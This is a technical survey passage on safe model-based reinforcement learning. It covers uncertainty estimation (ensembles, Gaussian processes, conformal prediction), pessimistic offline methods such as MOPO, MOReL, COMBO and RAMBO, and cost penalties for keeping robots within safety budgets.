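Anyone who takes a penalty formula from a paper needs to check its constants. The average here uses occupancies that add up to 1. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) has γ in front of the average instead of γ/(1 − γ). The plain γ is correct if the paper's occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ). Ma and colleagues also have a plain γ, because they compare average costs per step instead of total costs. A line in their proof drops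 a factor of 1/(1 − γ), but the final lemma is right. Lobel and Parr measure error by the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, so their version of the classical bound has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator.

Mixing these conventions at γ = 0.99 can make a penalty 100 times too small or too large. As and colleagues make it too large. They add γL/(1 − γ) times the Wasserstein distance to the cost of each step, although γL times the distance would be enough. Their guarantee still holds, but the policy has to be much more cautious than the lemma requires.

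### Staying safe at every step

A budget on cumulative cost tolerates a few mistakes, but a strict requirement never to leave a safe set is violated by any chance of leaving it. Suppose a policy never leaves the safe set in the model, but in reality each step has an independent 1% chance of being outside it. On average, the policy spends one step outside over 100 steps and five over 500. The average share of steps outside stays at 1%, and halving the model error would halve it. But the chance of staying inside throughout falls from 37% over 100 steps to 0.7% over 500.

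A rule that allows a small probability of leaving the safe set is easier to transfer from a model to the real system. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) transfer such a rule in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, for machines with an inner and an outer part. In a quadrotor, the inner part is the body's tilt, which determines how the drone accelerates, and the outer part is the drone's position and velocity. The position has no effect on the tilt. The researchers train a policy in a reduced model with only the outer part, in which the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a conventional controller turns the body towards the commanded tilt with some delay.

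Training in the reduced model limits the expected number of unsafe steps to η, so the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most η. To transfer this bound, Rabiei and colleagues show that the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions of the two systems is at most the sum of the largest one-step distances. Staying safe throughout is an event defined on the trajectory, so its probability can drop by no more than this sum. With an error of 0.001 per step, it drops by at most 0.1 over 100 steps. This limit grows only linearly with the horizon because a trajectory counts as unsafe whether it has one violation or fifty.

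Over a long flight even this sum could exceed 1, but the error need not be the same at every step. If the command stays constant, the controller closes in on it, and the expected tracking error shrinks by a factor α per step. Each change of command adds up to β times the size of the change. The full drone then stays safe with probability at least

1 − η − K(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α),

where e₀ is the initial tracking error, D limits the expected total change in the commands over the flight, and K says how strongly the tilt affects the distribution of the next position and velocity.

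For example, suppose η = 0.025, K = 0.2 per radian, e₀ = 0.05 radians, β = 0.1 and D = 2 radians. A controller that halves its error at each step (α = 0.5) guarantees a safe flight with probability 0.875. One that removes only a tenth of its error at each step (α = 0.9) guarantees 0.475. Rabiei and colleagues suggest making up for the loss with a stricter limit in the reduced model, but that can recover at most 0.025, the part due to η. Any further improvement has to come from a better controller or steadier commands. The formula doesn't include the length of the flight, but D grows with every step if the policy keeps changing its commands.

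In a test of the approach, a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor had to reach a point exactly on the edge of the safe set, so any overshoot was a violation. The test covered controller response speeds from 2 to 12 radians per second and damping from 0.2 to 1.0, with 100 starting conditions for each setting. Violations occurred only when the speed was at most 5 and the damping at most 0.6, where the drone also tracked its commands worst. For each of the other settings, 100 flights without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

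The experiment supports the link between tracking and safety better than it supports the formula. Training limited the average cost per step to 0.025, whereas the theorem assumes that the total cost stays within that limit. In a flight of 200 steps, the average allows about five unsafe steps, while the theorem requires fewer than one in 40 flights to contain any. The theorem also needs some randomness in the motion, but the equations for the test drone have none. Without randomness, two slightly different tilts lead to distinct outcomes with a total variation distance of 1, so no finite K exists.

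## Estimating where a model is wrong

Computing a model's one-step error exactly requires the real dynamics, so every conservative method estimates it. The estimate usually comes from disagreement among several learned models, the variance of a Gaussian process, or the model's past errors.

### Ensembles of probabilistic networks

An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task. For a given state and action, each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state, with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². Training fits both by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded next states. The networks start from different random weights and process the data in different orders, and sometimes each trains on its own random resample. Their predictions end up close together where data are plentiful but spread out where data are scarce, because there the starting weights still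 influence the result.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this approach for neural networks in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) applied it to learned dynamics. On a simulated running task, its method matched the performance of a leading model-free algorithm and needed an eighth as much data.

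The ensemble's total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of σ_i² + average of (μ_i − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the mean of the members' means. The first part is the noise that the networks predict in the environment itself. The second part is their disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict that a robot will stop at 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres, each with a noise of 5 centimetres. Their disagreement, as a standard deviation, is only 1.4 centimetres. If they instead predict 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 metres, it is 18 centimetres, although the average prediction and the noise are the same.

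Only disagreement among the members calls for extra caution, because the model's predicted cost already includes the noise. After 10,000 crossings of the short route, every member would put the two-route robot's fall probability close to 0.10. The outcome of the next crossing would still be unpredictable, but the expected cost would be accurate. If there are only 20 recorded crossings, with one fall, and each member estimates the probability from its own resample, the estimates average 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Adding one standard deviation to the predicted cost gives about 0.10, which happens to be correct, and the robot then takes the short route about half the time.

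Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six ways of turning an ensemble's outputs into a single estimate of model error, using two simulated robots, a runner and a one-legged hopper. They trained policies in learned models without any penalty, picked the policies whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed each predicted step in the true simulator. The square root of the total variance had a rank correlation with the actual error of 0.61 on the runner and 0.79 on the hopper, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On data recorded from other policies, the correlation for the runner was 0.82, so its estimate was less reliable in the states reached by policies that exploited the model's errors.

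The largest predicted noise alone did almost as well, at 0.58 and 0.73. But these robots move without randomness, so high predicted noise probably indicated a poor fit. In an environment with real noise, the same measure could penalise harmless randomness.

### Stopping a rollout when the networks disagree

Disagreement between predictions can also limit how long a policy trains on the model's predictions before returning to real data. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) measures this disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). If the means differ by 1 centimetre, the divergence is 0.5 when the predicted noise σ is 1 centimetre and 0.005 when it is 10 centimetres.

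The method averages this divergence over all pairs of networks at each step and ends the rollout when the sum of these averages reaches a limit. To set the limit, the developers train the networks on a small first batch of data and choose a rollout length for that stage. If they choose five steps and the divergence over those steps adds up to 0.10, the limit is 0.10. Later, a rollout with a divergence of 0.005 per step can continue for 20 steps, while one with 0.05 per step stops after two. A second rule mixes real data into training when the average divergence is too high. If the average is twice its limit, at least half of the training data must be real.

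On three simulated running tasks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than model-free safe algorithms to reach similar performance. It also incurred less safety cost while learning. On one task, where a four-legged robot runs between walls it can knock over, the method accumulated a cost of about 18,000 before finding a safe policy with the target reward, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for the other safe algorithms. On a task with a moving obstacle, the advantage over the best alternative was smaller, 58,000 against 100,000.

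During training, the policies stayed within budget slightly less consistently than those of the other safe algorithms, and each comparison uses two to four training runs. The method's theory requires a limit on the largest model error, but the algorithm limits average disagreement, so it has no strict guarantee. It also did poorly in early tests on the Safety Gym benchmark, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to missing information in the observations and strong correlations between state variables.

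### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty directly from the location of the data. It starts from a prior guess μ₀(z) of what follows from z, a state and action together. The guess can come from a simulator. A kernel k(z, z′) describes how closely the guess's error at z should resemble its error at z′. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formulas for the updated prediction and its variance after observing outcomes y at inputs Z:

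μ(z) = μ₀(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − μ₀(Z))

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here k(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and each recorded input, K is the matrix of kernel values between recorded inputs, and σ_w² is the noise variance.

Suppose a simulator predicts a robot's stopping distance, with a prior standard deviation of 10 centimetres for its error and 1 centimetre for noise. In one real test at 1.0 metre per second, the robot stops 8 centimetres later than predicted. If the kernel's correlation falls to 0.61 at a speed difference of 0.5 metres per second and to 0.01 at 1.5, the formulas give:

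| Speed (m/s) | Correction to the simulator (cm) | Standard deviation σ (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +7.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | +4.8 | 8.0 |
| 2.5 | +0.1 | 10.0 |

The variance formula uses the recorded inputs but not the outcomes, so σ would be the same even if the robot had stopped 80 centimetres late, a result that should cast doubt on the whole set-up.

The attraction of Gaussian processes is a theorem that turns σ into a strict limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f satisfy

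|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z)

for every input and after every episode at once. The multiplier is β = B + √(2(G + 1 + ln(m/δ))), where m is the number of state variables and G is the most that the observations so far could have reduced the uncertainty. B limits how far the true dynamics depart from the prior guess, on a scale that the kernel defines.

In the stopping example, B = 2 implies that the simulator is never wrong by more than 20 centimetres. With one observation and δ = 0.05, G is 2.3 and β is about 5.55. At 1.0 metre per second, the theorem limits the error in the correction to 5.5 centimetres. At 1.5 metres per second, the limit is 44 centimetres, which is worse than the assumed 20 centimetres, so the theorem is useful at that speed only with more data.

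It also requires normally distributed noise, the right kernel and a valid B. If an engineer sets B too low, the intervals are narrow but carry no guarantee. Vignola and colleagues point out that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one no policy can be certified as safe before it runs. Large datasets are also hard to handle because K has a row for every recorded step. Faster approximations exist but tend to underestimate the variance.

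### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction works with any model, because it uses only the size of past errors. The developer collects K errors on data the model has not trained on, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at rank (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. The next error is then within the margin with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 errors and α = 0.02, the margin is the 98th smallest error. With fewer than 49 errors, the required rank exceeds K, so no finite margin can give 98% confidence.

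This guarantee assumes that the next error comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, which fails when a robot keeps changing its policy. Adaptive conformal prediction therefore adjusts α after every step:

α_new = α_old + η(α_target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.02 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers α from 0.02 to 0.0102, which widens the margin. It takes 49 steps without a miss to bring α back. The adjustment keeps the long-run share of misses near 2%, but it does not prevent them from occurring at the worst moments.

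*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the margin to a safety measure h, which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. At each step, a filter changes the planned action as little as possible so that the predicted h is at least 30% of its current value plus the margin. If h is now 0.10 and the margin is 0.02, the predicted next value must be at least 0.05. The learned model is "control-affine", meaning that for any given state, the next state is a linear function of the action. This makes the filter's calculation about seven times faster than with a comparable model that lacks this structure. The paper's text reverses the effect of α on the margin, but its formula is right.

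The simulated tests of the filter started from models with wrong masses and, for a quadrotor, an unmodelled wind. A run counted as safe if h stayed positive throughout training. For a cart balancing a pole, 19 of 100 runs were safe without the margin and all 100 with it. For the quadrotor, the margin raised the number from 0 to 98. A small margin was enough because the violations without it were shallow. The lowest h averaged −0.013 for the cart and −0.029 for the quadrotor. The 2% target applies to steps, and a run has many, so the results are better than the theory promises. One likely reason is that many misses are in the harmless direction or happen far from the edge of the safe region.

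### Checking and repairing the scale

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as it implies. If errors are normally distributed, about 68% of them should fall within one predicted standard deviation of zero, and about 95% within two. A developer can check this by measuring these shares, called coverage, on data the model was not trained on.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, checked a published five-member ensemble for a four-legged robot. Disagreement among the members serves as a penalty during policy training. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one σ. Even one step ahead, only 16% were. For 68% of the errors to be within one σ, σ would have had to be 6.6 times larger one step ahead, 31 times larger over 100 steps, and 42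 times larger over 368 steps.

Singh traced part of the problem to the design. The five members share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. At each step, the software also feeds the average prediction back to all five, which stops their differences from building up. When each member continued from its own prediction, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The predicted noise was useless because the training formula rewarded a variance of zero.

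The simplest correction is to multiply σ by the factor that gives the right coverage on separate data. Singh fitted one factor for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on a tenth episode. Coverage at one σ was then within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. For 100-step predictions, coverage at two σ was only 84%, because very large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. These errors matter most for safety. When Singh trained models and then tested them on new episodes, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 checks.

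The one-step factor matters for a cost penalty because the telescoping identity adds up one-step errors. A developer could make up for a factor of 6.6 with a larger penalty weight λ if the same factor holds in the states that the new policy visits. Singh trained no policies, so the effect of the wrong scale on safety is unknown.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Neither disagreement nor calibration can reveal an effect that is absent from the recorded data. There is a 12% chance that the two-route robot's 20 recorded crossings contain no falls. In that case, every resample also contains no falls, and every member estimates the fall probability at 0. The disagreement is 0 although the error is 0.10, and the robot always takes the short route.

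More crossings would correct that mistake, unless they all leave out the same condition. Suppose the floor is wet half the time, and the robot falls in 18% of wet crossings and 2% of dry ones, so the overall probability of a fall is 0.10. If the developers record 2,000 crossings, all of them dry, the members' estimates average about 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The error is 0.08, about 26 times the disagreement. Adding three standard deviations to the cost still gives 0.03, which is within the budget of 0.05. Further dry crossings would shrink the disagreement but leave the error unchanged. Disagreement among randomised simulators has the same weakness if none of them includes a wet floor.

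*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports that disagreement between models can fall when their error rises. Three networks predicted from camera images how a T-shaped block would move when a simulated arm pushed it. When the floor became slippery partway through a run, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while the networks' disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change of lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in only 2% of slippery ones.

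The training data contained only one level of friction, so the networks could predict well without learning to infer friction from the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak removed this motion from the input images, the predictions barely got worse, even on the slippery floor. They therefore expect a more varied ensemble would not help, though they did not test one. Their networks received only about 5% as much training as the original model, but the fully trained original also ignored the motion.

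Papers that penalise disagreement often assume that it rises with error outside the training data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), for example, describes the two as "typically highly correlated". Recent measurements support this mainly for familiar states and short predictions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.68 for one family of image-based models with actions from a trained policy, and 0.03 with random actions. Two other families had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 on a mixture of conditions. In Khan and Šiljak's task, the correlation under normal conditions fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by 15 steps.

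Long rollouts can even make disagreement misleading. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of model behind earlier versions of the Dreamer agent. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, its predictions drifted back towards familiar ones. Disagreement fell while the predictions moved further from the robot's true position, and the model overestimated the rewards. A stopping rule like that of Zanger and colleagues would let such a rollout continue. This does not happen in every model, as disagreement in Khan and Šiljak's networks kept rising over 50 steps.

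A Gaussian process would also fail to detect the wet floor if its inputs did not include wetness, because σ depends only on how close the inputs are to recorded ones. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, however, the gap between the predicted and observed next state roughly doubled, so a conformal margin based on recent errors would have widened. But it would have widened only once the floor was slippery, too late to help choose a policy before deployment.

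## Pessimistic models learned from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state, without any further trials in the real environment. The approach suits medicine, driving and industrial control, where records are plentiful and experiments can injure people. But further trials would let the learner correct some of its model's mistakes by refitting the model to new data. Without them, an optimistic error about an untried action lasts until deployment.

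Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed several ways to make a learned model pessimistic about whatever the records leave out. Most of them build on the same training procedure. The developer fits an ensemble of networks to the records and runs the current policy in the model for a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states. The policy then trains on a mixture of recorded and generated transitions. Training also fits a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards

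r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The critic therefore learns partly from its own estimates.

### MOPO: a penalty on reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy in the learned model with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an upper limit on the model's one-step error. This is the correction from the telescoping identity, applied to reward instead of cost. If u limits the total variation distance and rewards lie between 0 and r_max, a weight of λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) ensures that every policy earns at least as much in reality as in the penalised model.

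A second result limits how much the caution can cost. Let U(π) be the expected discounted sum of u when policy π runs in the model. The policy π̂ that is best in the penalised model satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π.

The proof has three steps. First, the real return of π̂ is at least its penalised return. Second, the penalised return of π̂ is at least that of π, because training selects the policy with the highest penalised return. Third, the penalised return of π is at most 2λU(π) below its real return, because the model can underestimate π's return by up to λU(π) and the penalty subtracts another λU(π).

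The policy that produced the records mostly visits states where the model is accurate, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better. However, the theorem still allows a large shortfall. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and an average u of 0.001 along the recorded policy's path, the return of MOPO's policy could be up to 19.8 lower than the recorded policy's, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

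The theorem also requires a valid error estimate u, which nobody has. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The developer chooses λ by experiment.

The method was tested on D4RL, a set of benchmark datasets from simulated robots, where a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The "real environment" in these tests was therefore also a simulator. On data recorded while a one-legged hopper was being trained, the penalty raised the score from 49.8 to 67.5. On a mixture of expert and mediocre hopper data, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, though results varied widely between runs.

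MOPO did better than the other methods tested when the task required behaviour missing from the recorded data. In one test, the data showed a two-legged robot learning to run, and the new reward was for jumping as high as possible. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the same method without a penalty and 1,070 for the best method without a dynamics model.

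### MOReL: an absorbing state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Known pairs keep the model's predictions. An unknown pair leads straight to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold.

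Yu, Thomas and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. But it can also lead the policy through a region where the model is badly wrong, if the reward beyond that region is large enough. HALT prevents this if the threshold excludes the region.

If rewards lie between −R and R and κ = R, a policy's return in the pessimistic model exceeds its real return by at most

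2γRα/(1 − γ)²,

plus a term for errors in the starting states. This is the simulation lemma's bound for a reward range of 2R, so over long horizons it is useful only if the model is very accurate.

Pessimism can also make the learned policy worse than the best policy for the real environment, especially if that best policy would soon reach situations the recorded data doesn't cover. If it would first do so at step T, MOReL's policy may fall short of it by up to 2Rγ^T/(1 − γ), in addition to the losses from model error. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 73 for T = 100 but only 1.3 for T = 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, because the shortfall comes from gaps in the data.

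In the MOReL experiments, a policy trained in an ordinary learned model improved at first, but on three of four simulated robots it often got worse after a few hundred updates. With the absorbing state HALT added to the model, the policy improved steadily, and its return in the model never substantially exceeded its real return. MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses an absorbing state, but gives it a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward, which is pessimistic only where continuing would have earned more than 0.

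### COMBO: lower values for generated data

MOPO and MOReL both need an error estimate. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that offline learning can do without one. On the jumping task and another that required new behaviour, they found that MOPO's estimate predicted the model's actual error poorly. COMBO changes the critic instead, by adding a term to its training loss:

β × (average Q over generated pairs − average Q over recorded pairs).

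Minimising this term lowers the critic's values for state-action pairs the policy generates in the model and raises them for pairs in the records. If the critic is a table, each update subtracts β(ρ − d)/m from a pair's value, where ρ is the pair's share of the generated data, d its share of the records and m its share of the training mixture. Suppose a pair makes up 10% of the generated data and 2% of the records, and the mixture contains equal parts of each. The update then subtracts β × 0.08/0.06, or about 1.33β, from the pair's value. If the two shares are swapped, it adds the same amount.

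COMBO penalises a policy for departing from the recorded data, whether or not the model is wrong there. Lu and colleagues found that a model's error does not necessarily grow with distance from the data, and that ensemble penalties detect the error better than they detect the distance. COMBO may therefore restrict a policy where the model generalises well.

For a large enough β, the critic's average value over the starting states is no higher than the true average, although the critic can still overestimate individual states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues also prove a "safe policy improvement" guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy's real return is at most a margin ζ below that of the policy that produced the records. "Safe" here refers only to reward, so a new policy could satisfy the guarantee and still collide more often than the old one.

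COMBO raised the score on the jumping task to 5,309. In another test, the recorded data came from a robot arm rewarded for opening a door, and the new task was to close it. COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, MOPO 65.8% and MOReL 42.9%.

### RAMBO: a model trained against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, put the pessimism into the dynamics themselves. They look for the policy with the highest return in the worst model that still fits the records. To approximate this, RAMBO first fits a model in the usual way and then alternates between two updates. One improves the policy on short rollouts. The other changes the model to reduce

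λV − average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions,

where V is the policy's return in the model. To lower V, the update compares each generated outcome, r + γV(s′), with the critic's expectation Q(s, a). It makes outcomes that beat the expectation less likely and disappointing ones more likely. Where there are many records, the likelihood term keeps the model close to the data. Elsewhere nothing opposes the change, and the predictions become steadily worse for the policy.

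In the idealised version, a policy's return in the worst model is, with high probability, no higher than its real return. RAMBO only approximates this, because it searches for the worst model in small steps and fixes λ (at 0.0003 or 0) instead of enforcing a limit on how far that model can be from the fitted one.

RAMBO averaged 68.9 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets and 57.9 without the adversarial updates, though on some datasets it did best without them. To get the 68.9, Rigter and colleagues ran three settings per dataset and kept the one that performed best in the true environment, which a developer without access to real trials cannot do. When they chose the settings from the training records alone, the average was 65.5. RAMBO averaged only 11 on simulated mazes, while the best method without a dynamics model averaged 63.

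### How far the benchmark can rank them

The table compares average scores on the same 12 datasets, as reported by Rigter and colleagues (2022) and by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*.

| Method | Rigter and colleagues, 2022 | Ni and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 34.5 | 70.3 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | not included |
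| COMBO | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | 68.9 | 68.9 |

MOPO moved from last place to first, probably because later researchers implemented and tuned it better. If so, tuning affects these scores more than the choice between the four designs does. VIPO, the best conservative method in the 2025 comparison, averages 83.6. D4RL also scores reward alone, with no separate cost and no budget.

### Whether conservatism is necessary

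If these penalties work by guarding against model error, a better model should make them less necessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. The uncertainty penalty then falls to zero, as it should for a perfect model. The score fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on the hopper's "medium" dataset, and from 115.2 to 7.7 on a walking robot's mixture of expert and mediocre data. Only the two-legged runner avoided a collapse, losing at most 22%.

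Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts. Suppose the records cover positions from 0 to 10 metres along a corridor, and each rollout starts at a recorded position and lasts five steps of at most 1 metre. A robot can then reach 15 metres only on the last step of a rollout. The critic uses its estimate of the value at 15 to update the value of the step from 14 to 15, but no training transition starts at 15, so nothing corrects that estimate. If it happens to be 1,000, the step from 14 looks worth 990 at γ = 0.99, and the policy learns to move towards 15 metres.

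In a small test problem with perfect dynamics, this effect alone ruined the policy, and correcting the values of 0.4% of the visited states repaired it. On D4RL, model exploitation could explain the critic's values only if the model's rewards were around 10⁸, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. Uncertainty penalties help because states at the edge of reach also tend to be far from the data. A high D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty protects a policy from model error.

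As a remedy, Sims and colleagues propose RAVL, which is pessimistic about values instead of dynamics. It trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate in each update. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored 101.6 and 103.5 on the two datasets above. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are highly accurate on the main benchmarks, and that RAVL may also need a dynamics penalty where the models are less accurate.

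Ni and colleagues drop the pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 networks as a sample of possible environments and maximises the average return across them. Each rollout uses a single network, and the policy uses its past observations, so it can learn to identify which kind of environment it is in and adapt.

A gambling example shows the possible benefit of NEUBAY's approach. The recorded data cover only the first of two levers, which pays out half the time. A policy trained with a large enough uncertainty penalty pulls that lever forever. NEUBAY's policy tries the second lever a few times, then keeps to whichever pays more. It loses a little if the second lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better. Such trials may exceed a robot's safety budget, because the robot would have to fall to learn that a floor is slippery.

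Without penalties, NEUBAY relies on long rollouts to protect against overestimated values. After H steps in the model, the critic's estimate is weighted by γ^H, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256. Rollouts often last between 64 and 512 steps, but NEUBAY still uses uncertainty as a stopping rule, ending them early if the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. When Ni and colleagues lowered this limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recorded data, rollouts became shorter, the critic's values exploded, and the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

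NEUBAY comes close to the conservative methods on its best benchmarks but does not overtake them on average. It scores 80.1 against VIPO's 83.6 on D4RL locomotion, and 64.7 against 73.3 on a second benchmark with less varied data. In the mazes, it scores 28.8 against 64.9 for the best conservative method with a dynamics model. It has the highest average on 7 of 33 datasets, mostly where the recorded behaviour was poor or varied.

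Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY changed little on average, while a large one lowered the locomotion score to 57.4. But on the hopper's "medium" dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The right penalty weight differed for each dataset, and Ni and colleagues found the best settings by testing in the true environment. They suggest restoring the penalties for safety-critical uses.

Papers from 2026 differ on whether learned models should be pessimistic. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* averages over models and avoids pessimism, on the grounds that it may harm generalisation. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* also averages over models, but it gives more weight to those that predict low values and requires the average to stay below the true return. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*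 trains the model to predict next states whose value is nearly the lowest in a set of possible states. Enlarging the set makes the model more pessimistic.

The disagreement is mostly about average reward in simulated tasks, where a failed policy harms nobody. A method that does better on most datasets and fails badly on a few can still have a higher average reward, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that can be deployed only once.

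### Robots trained in learned world models

In robotics, learned dynamics models are often called world models, and many recent ones generate video. Policies trained inside them can also exploit model errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using data from an expert policy that follows velocity commands. The useful range for the penalty's weight, λ, was narrow. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors. At 2.0 or above, the policy kept to familiar states and became too cautious. A weight of 1.0 gave steady improvement that carried over to the final evaluation.

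*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. From a single starting image, a video model generates a video of what the robot's actions would lead to, and a second model, trained on images and text, assigns a reward based on the video. The resulting policies performed better on real robot arms. Further training on an image of the actual test scene also improved performance, as did improving the world model and the policy in turn. Errors can enter if the video shows something impossible or if the second model misjudges what the video shows.

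*HaWMPO* (2026) warns that policies can learn to exploit such errors. An earlier system, WoVR, limits the damage by starting rollouts from selected frames of an episode, so that errors have fewer steps to build up, and by updating the world model as the policy changes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that covers WoVR, recommends allowing policy updates only where the data support the model. In *PlayWorld* (2026), robots play with objects on their own and record a wide range of contact events for the model to learn from, because small errors in predicted contact can quickly lead to impossible videos.

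### Why pessimism about reward does not keep a budget

None of the four designs from 2020 to 2022 includes a limit on safety costs, and pessimism about reward is a poor substitute for one. Suppose the two-route robot's ensemble gives an error estimate of 0.08 for the short route and 0 for the long one. With MOPO's penalty, the short route is worth 10 − 0.08λ and the long route 6. As with a fixed penalty for each fall, the robot either always takes the short route, which exceeds the budget, or never takes it, and the switch comes at λ = 50. With MOReL, the robot also always takes the short route if the threshold is above 0.08, because the route then counts as known, and never takes it if the threshold is lower, because the route then leads to HALT.

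COMBO can settle on a mixture of the two routes, because its penalty on a route grows as the policy takes that route more often than the operators did in the records. However, the mixture does not depend on falls. With β = 3 and equal shares of recorded and generated data, the two routes have equal value at q ≈ 0.5 if the operators took the short route in 20% of the records. This mixture happens to meet the budget. If they took the short route in half of the records, the values are equal at q ≈ 0.8, and the expected cost is 0.08.

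RAMBO offers no protection here if the rewards are known. A fall does not reduce the robot's reward, so the adversarial updates cannot lower the policy's return by making falls more likely, and they leave the fall probability at its fitted value. Even a budget enforced inside RAMBO's model would rely on that uncorrected probability. If the error estimate were added to the predicted cost instead, the budget would determine how often the robot may take the short route.

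## Raising predicted cost where the model is uncertain

CAP ("conservative and adaptive penalty") adds the model's estimated error to the predicted cost and leaves the reward unchanged. Ma and colleagues designed it for robots that alternate between acting in the real environment and refitting their model, so it has to keep cost within the budget while the model is still inaccurate. CAP adjusts the weight of the penalty using the cost measured when each policy runs in the real environment.

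### The penalised constraint

CAP looks for the policy with the highest return in the model, subject to a budget d on the expected discounted sum of

c(s, a) + γβu(s, a).

Here u is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the real outcome, and β is an upper limit on the expected future cost from any state. If a step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, β is 100. Setting u to 0.01 then adds 0.99 to the cost of a step, which is close to the maximum cost of 1.

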